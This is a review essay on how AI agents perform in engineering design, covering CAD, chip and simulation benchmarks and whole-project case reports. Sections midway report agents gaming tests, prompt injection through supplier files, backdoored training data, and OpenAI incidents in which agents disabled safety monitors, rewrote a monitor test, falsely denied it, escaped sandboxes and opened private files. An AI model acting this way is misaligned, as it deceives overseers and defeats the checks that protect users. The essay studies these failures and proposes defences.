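Agents catch some unit and sign errors when the result is absurd. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) records 21 sessions in which agents could watch a simulation of granular material while it ran. Two DeepSeek models wrote pascals into a column meant for kilopascals, saw a peak stress of 900,000 kilopascals and converted the column. Claude Opus 5.5 reversed a sign, noticed negative stresses on the walls and interrupted the run. An error that changed a result by 20% would have been much harder to spot.

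Much of the drop in success on tasks with several programs could come from having more steps, so it does not prove that handoffs between programs are unusually error-prone. Claude Opus 5 scored about 50 on single-program tasks. Four such tasks in a row, with independent failures, would all succeed about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and the model solved 8% of the tasks with several programs. However, each stage of those tasks is probably easier than a complete single-program task, so handoffs may well add errors of their own.

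### Prescribed steps and free choice

Gao and colleagues also set two versions of the same design problem. In the first, the agent had to extract the dimensions of a circuit board with one program, build an enclosure with a second, assemble the parts with a third and render a picture with a fourth. It had to deliver 18 files, including a log of the programs it used. In the second version, the agent could use any method and had to deliver only one file, containing the finished assembly.

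On the four problems that appeared in both versions of the main test, all 28 runs failed when the test prescribed the steps, while 13 of 28 succeeded when the models could choose their own. No model solved the hardest problem, which was to design an enclosure that conducts heat away from a voltage regulator.

The agents did better when they chose the design steps themselves, which could support high autonomy, but that version also required much less paperwork. On the camera mount, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed the prescribed version because its log was 478 bytes long and the minimum was 500. Qwen3.8 Max ran out of turns without producing the log. Both models passed the geometry checks in the free version, in 41 and 30 turns. The comparison shows that agents could design some of these enclosures, but it can't separate the benefit of choosing a method from that of delivering fewer files.

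The files that agents struggled to deliver are also useful to reviewers. An engineer can check a table of board dimensions before anyone builds an enclosure around them. If she receives only the finished assembly, she has to reconstruct the dimensions from it. Separating the stages of design, as Göpfert and colleagues recommend, also creates handoffs between stages. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent choose its tools and require only the few intermediate files that someone will check. Someone would still have to measure the result, since 15 of the 28 free runs failed.

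### Correct shapes that engineers cannot edit

*CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks how an agent built a part as well as its final shape, because engineers usually revise a CAD model after first saving it. When they change a dimension, they expect the holes and edges that depend on it to move too. All 200 tasks use FreeCAD, which the agents operated through screenshots.

One benchmark of AI agents in engineering software tested seven agents, based on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and four weaker models. The GPT-5.4 agent did best, passing 17.5% of the tasks. A human expert passed 87% with one attempt at each task. No agent passed any task in machining, structural simulation or technical drawing.

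Weaker agents mostly failed to save a file. Holo 3.1 claimed to have finished without saving anything in 15.5% of its runs, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 saved a readable but faulty file in another 45% of its runs, usually because the model in the file had the wrong structure or the agent had built it in the wrong way. Dong and colleagues conclude that as agents improve, they fail at later stages of the work, which fits the pattern of false completions.

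Giving agents command-line access did not solve this problem. On a subset of 50 tasks, the best such agent passed 16%, and the most common fault was again the structure of the file. A script can produce the right shape but leave out the editable steps an engineer would need to change it. This could be costly for a company that revises its products every year, but it would matter little for a part that a workshop makes once.

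### Newer models

Stronger models have come out since the ones tested in these two benchmarks. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested several of them on 100 FreeCAD tasks in September 2026. Its checking program gives each design a mark g for similarity to a reference shape and a mark s for its dimensions, then combines them as 2gs / (g + s), so a design that gets zero on either mark scores zero overall.

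Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5 50.9 with the same agent software. Almost all of the gain came from turning engineering drawings into CAD models, where the average rose from 62.6 to 84.7. On tasks that required building a part and then modifying it, the average rose only from 36.5 to 39.7. OpenAI's models improved more, from about 30 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 56.9 for GPT-6 Astra.

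Across the 13 systems tested, 30% of runs scored zero. In 359 of these 393 runs, the agent delivered output that failed on shape, dimensions or both, rather than crashing or leaving files missing. All 13 systems failed the same five tasks, each of which involved building and then modifying a part.

In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-6 Astra more closely on a small number of parts from engineering practice. They gave it drawings for three products with several parts each. One product fitted together, one had overlapping parts, and one could not be assembled because of missing features and wrong dimensions.

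The researchers also had the model rebuild 11 existing shapes as editable CAD models. Six were valid solids, and they changed ten dimensions in each. Of these 60 changes, 52 worked, but only four of the 11 CAD models were valid solids in which all ten changes worked. In one failure, making a housing deeper closed its holes with new material. Astra checked and revised its own designs, but some revisions increased the error, and correcting one fault sometimes introduced another.

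Newer models therefore make considerably fewer errors, but the main kinds of error remain. Gao and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so their results don't show whether false completion has also become rarer. Knowing this would be more useful than knowing the average score, because a model that fails 20% of the time and reports its failures needs less review than one that fails 10% of the time and reports success.

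### Faults outside the checks

A benchmark can measure how often an agent violates written requirements, but latent requirements are harder to measure. When GPT-6 Astra designed 12 products from written descriptions, all 12 met every listed requirement and 11 consisted of valid solids. Yet Zou and colleagues found gaps where parts should have joined, and drive components with no connection through which to transmit motion. Some designs also contained parts with no purpose, which look like ordinary mistakes rather than the hidden functions that worry Göpfert and colleagues.

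*EDA Bench* tests whether circuit boards designed by agents work in simulation. The best system produced 21 of 35 boards but scored only 4.58% overall, because most of those boards failed the functional checks. A benchmark that only tested whether the files opened would have rated this system far higher.

The checking programs can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues audited theirs with 96 reference solutions and 85 alternative ones, and after some repairs the programs accepted all of them. The programs also rejected all 42 faulty submissions, but these were either empty or contained a report without any design files. The audit is therefore good evidence that the programs seldom reject sound work, but weaker evidence that they catch subtle faults. *EDA Bench* used a more demanding test, with 35 boards that had deliberate structural faults, and none scored above 0.15 out of 1.

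A checker that compares designs with a reference can also penalize correct designs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their program may deduct marks from a correct shape because the agent built it through different steps. On one connector, two systems got all 44 dimensions right but scored only 0.42 because their similarity to the reference shape was low.

The reference result used to score agents is sometimes wrong. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents rebuilt a published simulation of a factory. Three of the new simulations followed the written specification literally, and all three gave longer production times than the published one, by a similar margin. The researchers traced the gap to an error in the published simulation, in which one operation occupied the wrong crane. Correcting it raised the production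 time from 4.84 to 4.98 working days per unit. Some agents that had simplified the rules came closer to the uncorrected figure than those that had followed them, so a benchmark that scored agents by their agreement with that figure would have ranked them higher.

Agents may also learn to satisfy a checker without doing the work, which is different from making an honest mistake. Scores don't measure how serious a failure is. The material left in the camera mount, the log that was 22 bytes too short and the channel cut from the wrong face each count as one failed run. A machinist could drill out the leftover material in a minute, and a customer would never notice the short log, but the misplaced channel makes the lid useless.

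## Experiments on misunderstood, gamed and manipulated design tasks

An agent can operate its software without a mistake and still deliver the wrong product. It may have misread the request, found a way to pass a test without meeting the need behind it, or followed an instruction that an outsider planted in a file. These errors are harder to spot than operating errors, such as a channel cut from the wrong face, because the files are complete and usually consistent with one another.

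### Requests with gaps

A correct request can still leave much of the design unspecified. *VeriLadder* (2026), which presents a system for improving chip specifications, gives the example of a request for a push-button debouncer, a small circuit that ignores the flicker of a button's contacts. The request leaves out how long the signal must stay stable, whether a high or a low output means "pressed", and what the output should be after a reset. A model has to guess these details unless it asks or checks the company's previous product, as a colleague would.

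Wrong guesses of this kind caused a significant portion of the errors that *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) found in AI-written circuit code. In one case, the task's designers wanted a circuit that detects any change in a signal, but the model built one that detects only a change from 0 to 1. In another, the model followed the task description literally and still failed, because the reference circuit set a starting value that was not in the description.

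Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VClare*, tested how defects in specifications affect AI circuit design. They took 156 small tasks in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and produced versions of the specifications with a contradiction, a missing detail or a vague phrase. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a correct circuit 81.8% of the time from the original specifications and 39.2% of the time from the defective ones. On 53 larger designs, the defects lowered its success rate only from 35.8% to 34.2%. Zhao and colleagues explain that long specifications repeat information, so the model can often work out the right meaning from the surrounding text. With the original specifications, the model already failed almost two thirds of the larger tasks, so its success rate also had less room to fall.

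Success on the small tasks fell to 20.8% when the researchers told the model that the specification might contain defects and asked it to fix them by itself. Two ways of involving an engineer worked better.

In one experiment, the model identified pairs of statements that seemed to conflict, and the engineer only had to choose which to trust. This raised success on contradictory specifications from 33.5% to 55.6%. For a circuit that rotates 100 bits, a single contradictory line had cut success to 10%, but all ten attempts passed after the engineer's choice. The method slightly worsened results when a detail was missing, since neither statement contained the answer, and worsened them considerably on the larger designs.

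The other method compared circuits instead of sentences. The model wrote ten circuits from the same specification, and a program simulated them and grouped those that behaved alike. If the leading groups disagreed, the engineer saw one input on which they differed and chose the right output. Success rose to 47.7% on the small tasks and 49.8% on the large ones. The second figure is well above the model's 35.8% with undamaged specifications, and voting without the engineer already reached 42.4%, so the method must also have removed ordinary coding mistakes. Both models in the study were small, but this kind of question seems useful at any level of capability, because an engineer can answer "should the light be on or off after a reset?" much faster than she can work out which sentence is missing from a specification.

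### What clarifying questions achieve

In mechanical design, *Clarify Before You Draw* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of asking clarifying questions on 2,469 written descriptions of parts, about half of which had a missing or conflicting dimension. Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone produced an unusable CAD file for 14.6% of the descriptions. When one copy of the model first checked the description and asked about problems, and another copy then wrote the CAD program, that share fell to 4.8% and the average geometric error fell by 60%. A pair of much smaller models, one trained to ask questions and one trained to write CAD programs, lowered the share of unusable files to 0.9% and cut the remaining error by 80%.

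These gains are probably larger than a design office would see. The researchers kept only ambiguous descriptions that had raised the geometric error at least tenfold, and an AI model that knew the right dimensions played the user. In another test, people wrote 100 ambiguous descriptions and answered the questions. The trained questioner still did best, but its score for resolving ambiguity was 0.79 out of 1, compared with 0.93 in the simulated test, and 12.2% of the files were unusable.

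Software experiments give a better idea of how much a project loses even after the agent has asked. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client for as long as it liked. It then had to deliver working software without further help. For two models, the researchers also measured success without questions and with the complete requirements:

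| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request and answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the loss for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Some of the remaining loss presumably came from questions the agents didn't think to ask, and some came from misunderstanding. Agents later misdescribed 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, delivered 67% of the projects.

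Li and colleagues had instructed the agents to clarify important details. Agents seem to ask much less without such an instruction. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, who often leave something out when they request information. On these information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or fewer. Across all tasks, only 24% of the 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had omitted, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated. Even when agents asked about the missing requirement on information tasks, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% when they had the original request.

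An engineer who has to answer three useless questions for every useful one will probably tell the agent to stop asking. Training can help agents ask fewer useless questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a small model learned to ask questions before a coding agent started work. It matched GPT-5, reaching 88% of the result possible with a full specification, with 41% fewer questions.

Another way to ask fewer questions is to compute whether the answer would change the design. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-guided clarification*, did this for topology optimization, in which a program computes where to place material to make a part as stiff as possible. They collected 36 examples from research papers. Each example left something unspecified, such as the exact position of a load. They listed the plausible readings of each example and computed a good design for each reading. In 26 examples,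 the design for the most obvious reading failed under another reading. It either broke a rule of the problem or was more than 5% more flexible than the best design found for that other reading.

Their program asks a question only if no design it has computed stays within the 5% margin under all the remaining readings. Apart from a few basic facts that it always requests, it asked 105 questions, whereas asking about everything would have taken 188. Each question it avoided required between four and five additional reference designs. That is worthwhile if a busy specialist has to answer the questions, but not if the customer is easy to reach. A design that passes all the listed readings can still fail badly under one that nobody listed.

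An agent can also make the choice itself and write it down. *MechFoundry* (2026) describes a coding agent that may receive only the name or picture of an object and has to decide which loads to simulate. Before it runs any simulation, it writes a brief that states the size and direction of each load, the face it acts on, and the reasons for the choice. For the television bracket, a brief would have stated the mistaken assumption of a folded arm in one line, and an engineer who read the brief could have corrected it.

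### A lighter arm that passes every test

Even a well-understood task can go wrong if the score leaves out something that matters. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward", where the reward is the score the agent tries to raise.

Suppose an agent has to make the arm of the television bracket as light as possible. The steel bends permanently at a stress of 235 megapascals. The simulation hangs 30 kg from the end of the arm, 0.4 m from the wall, and checks the stress and whether the arm sags more than 5 mm. It includes no sideways load. A bar's resistance to sagging grows with the cube of its height but only in proportion to its width, so the agent makes the arm tall and thin.

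| | Square bar, 17 × 17 mm | Flat bar on edge, 30 × 4 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.91 kg | 0.38 kg |
| Sag under the television | 4.3 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Stress under the television | 144 MPa | 196 MPa |
| Sideways bending under a 50 N push | 0.7 mm | 32 mm |
| Stress from the push alone | 24 MPa | 250 MPa |

The flat bar weighs less than half as much as the square one, sags less and passes the stress check. But if someone swings the television to the end of its travel and pushes a little further, with a force equal to the weight of about 5 kg, the end of the arm moves 32 mm sideways and the steel bends permanently. The simulation was accurate for the load it included, but it did not include this sideways push.

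A human designer might have chosen a thicker bar out of habit and never noticed that the sideways load was missing. An agent that is better at optimizing removes more of the material that no test requires, so a missing load case does more damage. In an extreme example, Yang and Wang optimized a flat cantilever, a beam fixed at one end, for a load at mid-height on its free end, then moved the load down to 35% of the height. The beam became more than 2,000 times as flexible as the best design for the new position, because the load now acted on almost empty space. The exact factor depends on the tiny stiffness that the program assigns to empty space, so it does not describe a real beam. With a thin strip of solid material along the loaded edge, the beam was only 4% more flexible than the best design.

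This problem is much older than language models. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and rewarded them for moving fast. Falling over was an easy way to gain speed, so he let each creature settle on the ground before measuring its speed. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to build an oscillator from real transistors. Some of the circuits produced the desired signal by picking up radio waves from nearby computers, and would presumably have failed in another room. Sims had to correct his measurement, while Bird and Layzell would have had to shield their circuit from its surroundings. *AI Finds A Way* similarly distinguishes flawed scores from environments with too few constraints, and adds that the distinction is fuzzy.

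### How often agents game their tests

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Of the five tasks in physical engineering, three were to rebuild parts from drawings or scans, one was to size concrete buildings, and one was to design an electric aircraft. The agents could test their work on some examples, but their final score came from hidden cases.

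Deliberate gaming was rare. Cole and colleagues reviewed all 2,912 runs and found 38 (1.3%) in which the agent's commands showed an attempt to raise the score without doing the engineering. Ten were on one CAD task, where the agents wrote programs that returned stored copies of the example parts instead of building new ones from the drawings. Other agents tried to hide forbidden edits from the checking program or reconstruct the hidden test data. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3% of its runs.

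A much larger problem was that the agents' work fitted the examples too closely. On a 100-point scale, it scored an average of 18 points higher on the examples than on the hidden cases. In physical engineering, the gap was 13 points. In its best attempt at one CAD task, Gemini 4 Argon rebuilt two example parts perfectly. On hidden parts of the same kinds, it scored 0.14 out of 1 for a flange and zero for a bracket, whose leaning upright it had replaced with a short, straight block. Part of the 18-point gap arose because some hidden cases deliberately differed from the examples. Where both came from the same kind of data, the gap was about 11 points. When asked to predict their scores on the hidden cases, the agents overestimated by an average of 21 points.

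The difference can be even larger in software. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, for example, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognized the test inputs and looked up the answers.

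Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking. That seems too broad, because a bracket that holds its load and turns on its hinge may still jam when it has to do both, and this could simply be poor design. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling rates from different studies, and asks researchers to report whether the agent could inspect the tests and whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole. Cole and colleagues' 1.3% figure covers attempts to cheat, while the 18 points measure how much the work falls short on new cases. Either problem can leave a customer with a broken bracket, but the company should find out which one it has, because it can stop cheating by protecting the test, while work that fits the examples too closely calls for a broader test.

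### Tests that the agent cannot see

The evidence for protecting the test from tampering is fairly good. Cole and colleagues ran their checker in a separate environment with a clean copy of its code, and collected only the files the agent was supposed to deliver. No attempt to tamper with the checking raised a score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) lists other ways to attack a checker, such as exploiting how it reads a file or crashing it to avoid a bad result. The benchmark gives no credit when a check crashes, and a design office could do the same when a simulation fails to finish.

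According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), researchers often build a programming task by copying a project's full history and resetting it to an earlier date, and agents may also try to recover the finished solution from that copy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers removed such history from its training tasks, graded the work in a separate environment, and gave no reward for detected hacks. Beam still attempted to game 9 of its 208 runs in *OWE-Bench*. It is unknown whether it would have done so more often without these measures, but a company should not rely on the model's training alone.

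Visible tests remain useful for comparing designs, even when their scores are too high. In the aircraft task, agents could measure components, write their own physics models and fly a few practice flights. A simulator the agents could not run then flew each aircraft 34 times, varying the wind and making small changes to how the aircraft was built. On this task and two of the CAD tasks, the visible scores were 13 to 19 points too high, but picking the attempt with the highest visible score out of eight still gave 66% to 83% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given. An engineer can therefore use the agent's own tests to decide which of two brackets is better, but not whether the better one is good enough to sell.

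Asking the agent to check more carefully does not seem to solve this. Cole and colleagues had new runs work on finished building designs and page layouts for another hour, and told half of them to test every change against the existing version. The runs told to test left the work unchanged 18% of the time, compared with 3% for the others, but their average score was practically the same. The additional checks used the same examples as before. On the concrete buildings, where the examples closely resembled the hidden cases, visible scores were at most about 3 points too high to begin with.

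What a test covers therefore matters more than how often the agent runs it. For the bracket, somebody other than the agent should write a few load cases, including the sideways push, and keep them out of the agent's files. This protects against an agent that designs only for the loads it knows about, but it doesn't help if the engineers have also forgotten the sideways push.

### Planted instructions and poisoned training data

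A design agent reads many files written by strangers, such as suppliers' data sheets and customers' CAD models. Göpfert and colleagues worry about instructions hidden in a part's name, and the same concern applies to all of these files. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from text they are only meant to read. A sentence planted in a file could get an agent to favour one supplier's bolts or skip a check.

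Syed and colleagues cite a test with 1,054 cases in which planted text misled an agent based on GPT-4 about one time in four, and more often when the attacker reinforced the instruction. GPT-4 is several generations old and the test did not involve product design, so this number is a poor estimate for a current design agent. Such manipulation may be harder to notice in design than elsewhere, since someone reviewing a finished bracket, for example, has little reason to reread the bolt supplier's data sheet, where the text could be planted.

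An attacker can also act earlier, by corrupting a model's training data. The model may then behave normally until its input contains a particular cue, which researchers call a backdoor trigger. A circuit designed by such a model could pass its ordinary tests and still contain a fault the attacker wanted, and chips are hard to correct after manufacture. Inspecting the agent's input files would not reveal the corruption, because it is in the model. Independent tests would help only if they happened to activate the fault.

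Syed and colleagues review several defences, including training models to prioritise some instructions over others and separating untrusted text from commands. They caution that the results are not directly comparable because the defences work in different parts of the system. A company can also assume that some manipulation will succeed, and limit what a misled agent can do.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

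Agents can misuse their permissions even when no attacker is involved. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI reported two cases from its own software work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) summarizes them, and Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) gives more detail.

On October 3, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' feedback from Slack into test tasks. To prevent leaks, he told it not to send any messages. When a fault in the monitoring system stopped the work, he asked the agent to change where the system stored its data and run the job again. The agent passed this repair to a second agent, which at first planned to keep the necessary alerts. The first agent then decided that "no messages" also ruled out these alerts, and the second agent switched off the automatic alerts to OpenAI's security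 team.

Three days later, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra had to move a program, using existing code that had no monitor as a model. Another agent had warned that nobody should disable the program's monitor, even temporarily, but an agent working under Astra removed it from the new version. That agent also changed the test for the monitor so that it checked that the monitor was absent. Astra did not mention the removal in its final report and, when the user asked, falsely denied having removed the monitor.

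OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI thinks this may be "benign" over-persistence, but it has no satisfying explanation and is still investigating.

The rewritten test is the most instructive detail for product design. Rewriting it has the same effect as raising the bracket's sag limit instead of stiffening the arm. If the agent had been able to read the test but not change it, the test would have failed and somebody would probably have investigated. The false denial is another reason to examine the files instead of asking the agent what it did. OpenAI has since extended its automatic review to detect and stop attempts to disable monitoring, and is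 developing rules that end any job that lacks the monitoring it needs.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Incidents in 2026 show that AI agents can reach outside their sandboxes. The Korea Times reports that in July, a group of OpenAI agents left their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* describes another case, on September 20. An agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post and reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses, which the network restrictions had not fully covered.

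OpenAI's monitoring detected the September breach after about 15 minutes, and a person began examining it three minutes later, but the run continued until about two and a half hours after the breach. In that time, a design agent could order parts or send a faulty file to a machine shop. An alert is therefore a weak substitute for a barrier that prevents such actions. OpenAI added two independent barriers, each able to block the route the agent had used, and restricted address lookups to a short list. US agencies also recommend testing such controls before relying on them and sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

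Permissions can also be too broad when an agent's purpose is harmless. In June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian health portal and opened some private files. Australian authorities found no access to individuals' personal data. OpenAI discovered the case only in August, during a review of its models' activity. An agent looking for a price or a material property could do the same.

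Isolating agents from the internet may reduce their performance less than one would expect. Cole and colleagues had five models attempt all 26 tasks with and without web search. Search changed the average score by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the agents used it, they mostly looked up details such as the syntax of a command, and most of the ideas they found also appeared in the same model's offline runs. The tasks came with documentation and data, so isolation would hinder an agent more if it had to find parts currently on sale. A company could give such an agent a saved catalogue with prices and let a person place the order.

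## Case reports of complete design projects

A few teams have let AI agents carry out a whole design project and published the results. The projects used the simulators that engineers work with, and one team sent its design to an outside certification body. However, each report covers only one or a handful of designs and usually comes from the people who built the agent.

### A floating foundation for a wind turbine

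The largest of these products is a steel foundation that floats in deep water, held by mooring lines, and carries a 20-megawatt wind turbine. Tianyi Yu, Chengxing Tao and colleagues, most of them at Zhejiang University, describe its design in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*. People supplied the owner's wishes, the sea conditions and the certification rules in ordinary language. A system called The AI Engineer then worked in four phases.

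In phase one, a language model turned the request into a structured specification. Phase two produced the shape. Starting from a published reference platform, an optimization program removed steel from lightly stressed regions and added it to highly stressed ones. The system then enlarged the platform for the bigger turbine, keeping the heights and multiplying the horizontal dimensions by roughly the square root of the ratio of the turbines' power ratings, so a turbine four times as powerful would get a platform about twice as wide. A second optimizer adjusted the diameters and wall thicknesses of the tubes, and a simulator called Zwind computed the combined effects of wind, waves, moorings and turbine control. Phase three produced drawings and a design report. In phase four, an automated reviewer scored the design.

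Conventional optimizers, not the language model, found the shape. The model chose which program to run next and responded to failures by choosing from a fixed set of corrective actions. People spent about three months of working time connecting the tools and calibrating the reviewer. The team also included the chief scientist of the 20-megawatt demonstration project TuQiang and the chief engineer of its foundation.

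TuQiang, which more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years, was also the baseline. The AI system's design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt instead of 278, which saves 8.1%, or 450 tonnes in total. The estimated cost also falls by 8.1%, from 19,800 to 18,197 yuan per kilowatt. Both designs cost about 71,220 yuan per tonne of steel, so the team seems to have scaled the cost with the steel, and the cost saving is probably not a separate gain. If some costs do not depend on the amount of steel, the real cost saving is smaller.

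When a simulation fails to reach a solution, one corrective action the system can take is to relax the solver's tolerance, the error that the solver accepts before it stops. Engineers sometimes do this too, and the system logs its actions. Still, this gives the system some control over the tool that evaluates its design, which conflicts with the separation that Göpfert and colleagues recommend. Running the final design again at the original tolerance would remove most of the doubt.

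### Whether the automated reviewer predicts certification

The reviewer scores each design from 0 to 100 on five criteria and combines the scores with fixed weights: 30% for steel use, 25% for cost, and 15% each for capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life. The search can end when a design scores at least 85 overall, has no score below 60 and has met the strength, fatigue and motion limits in simulation. The best design scored 91. The team submitted it to the China Classification Society, which checks ships and offshore structures against technical rules, and received an Approval in Principle. Yu and colleagues conclude that the threshold of 85 is a "faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment".

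Their evidence does not support this conclusion. Steel use and cost make up 55% of the score, but a certifier mainly wants to know whether the platform is safe. A design that scored 60 for steel use and cost and 100 for everything else would get 78 overall, so the reviewer would reject it even though the platform might be safe. A design that scored 60 for fatigue life and 90 for everything else would get 85.5 and pass.

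An even bigger problem is that the team set the threshold at the 90th percentile of reference projects that had already passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten of those approved projects scored below it. A score above 85 may well indicate an economical design, but a lower score does not predict rejection.

The team also scored its 11 reference projects against certification rules and compared the results with the reviewer's scores. The rank correlation was 0.717, where 1 means both methods put the projects in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. With 11 projects, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.2 and 0.9. The team produced both sets of scores, so the correlation shows that two of its own methods roughly agree. Scores from a certifier would be a much better test.

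The single submission was the only such test. A rule that approved every design would have predicted its success equally well. One pass in one attempt is compatible with a true pass rate as low as 5%. The team would also have to submit some low-scoring designs to find out whether the threshold separates good designs from bad ones.

The design also changed during the review. The certifier's panel asked three rounds of questions, first about the basic concept and its stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme conditions. In response, the team ran further analyses and revised the design, so the approved version differs slightly from the one that scored 91. The team could use the system's detailed log to trace each questioned number to the calculation behind it.

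An Approval in Principle confirms that a concept is feasible and meets the relevant rules at that stage. People still have to do the detailed design, plan the welds and inspections, and get the final approvals. They also have to assess the effects of breaking waves, which requires wave basin tests or simulations that take a lot of computation. The project shows that such a system can produce a concept that an outside panel accepts after revisions, but the reviewer's score is not a substitute for that panel.

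### The stent and an industrial optimizer

In the stent project, people set the task and GPT-6 Astra made the design decisions. Starostina and colleagues report that the model could change roughly 1,650 values but gave whole groups of bends the same shape, so 27 to 40 numbers are enough to describe most of its designs. An engineer normally has to choose such groups before an optimizer can start.

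The agent reached a 32% lower strain score in 15 simulations. Meshing differences cannot explain this reduction, because rebuilding practically the same design changed the score by at most 2% of its original value.

The researchers gave the same starting design and number of simulations to Tosca, a commercial program that improves a shape by moving the points on its surface in small steps. Tosca lowered the strain score by 10% by its third simulation, but its later designs were worse. It was set to reduce the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, and that fell by 39%, but strain built up in small regions near the links and supports that it could not change. Like the agent that made the bracket's arm tall and thin, Tosca improved the quantity it was optimizing but worsened another.

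When Tosca started from a design that Astra had proposed in a single call, it did better, ending 20% below the original score. Starostina and colleagues explain that Tosca can refine a shape but cannot change its proportions. The original stent needed new proportions, and the agent made its straight legs a fifth longer.

This result does not prove that the agent is generally better than industrial software. Tosca ran with standard settings and without the limits on inner width and shortening. Two set-ups closer to the researchers' score failed to improve the original design, but they accept that an expert might find one that works. They also ran the agent on the stent only twice, once while still developing the method, so nobody knows how much its results vary.

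Two smaller problems suggest that agents are most useful when a design has far more values than anyone could test. On a plate with a hole, Tosca's own example, four language models beat Tosca in 9 of 12 runs. On a single bend with only four values, the main alternative to the agents was Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose the next trial. It lowered the strain by 8.6% to 15.4%. Only one of six language models met the researchers' preset standard of beating Bayesian optimization's median result in at least two of three sessions, although two of the six ran only once.

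The researchers also had a design checked in a more detailed model that the agent had never seen. This model includes metal damage and the crimping of the stent onto its balloon, which the agent's simulation left out. The design they checked was an earlier one with a 25% lower strain score, not the one with the 32% improvement. In the detailed model, it had 14% less strain than the original and 63% less damage at its worst spot.

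The check also found disadvantages. The share of metal damaged enough for small pores to start joining up rose from 7.0% to 8.6%, crimping took about 16% more force, and some facing tips touched. The agent's simulation did not include crimping, so it did not penalize the last two problems. This evidence supports a real but smaller improvement for the earlier design. The later design still needs the same check, and both would need physical tests.

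### Why a person wrote the simulation set-up

Starostina and colleagues wrote the stent's simulation set-up themselves because, in their test with a metal bar, the weakest of six language models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success. The models had to find the shape that strained least under tension, without using more metal or lowering the pulling force. The right answer was a bar of constant width.

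Five of the models produced a study that measured the right thing in 10 of 11 sessions. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, did so in only one of nine. In five sessions, it never got the starting design to run, partly because the researchers' software did not pass on error messages properly. In the other three, it accepted a simulation that ran but was wrong, with faults that included a material that always springs back instead of one that bends permanently, a pulling force of zero, and a strain of zero.

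A simulation that always gives zero strain makes every bar look perfect, and repeating it will never reveal the mistake. The researchers could recognize the error because they knew the right answer, but nobody knows the best stent design. When the researchers supplied the simulation, Qwen 3.5 also lowered the strain in the single bend by about 10% in two sessions. Some agents can therefore improve a design even though they can't build the test for it.

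The stronger models were much more reliable, so this argument may weaken as models improve. Still, one failure in 11 is a lot for a step that every later result depends on, and the bar was far simpler than the stent. A strong agent could reasonably draft the set-up if an engineer then tests it on a case with a known answer.

### How agents design chips

Engineers usually describe a digital chip in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what the circuit does in each clock cycle. Simulators test the circuit's behaviour, and other programs turn the code into logic gates, arrange and connect them, and check that signals arrive in time. Before manufacture, a design-rule check confirms that the factory can produce the shapes in the layout, and a layout-versus-schematic check confirms that the layout matches the intended circuit.

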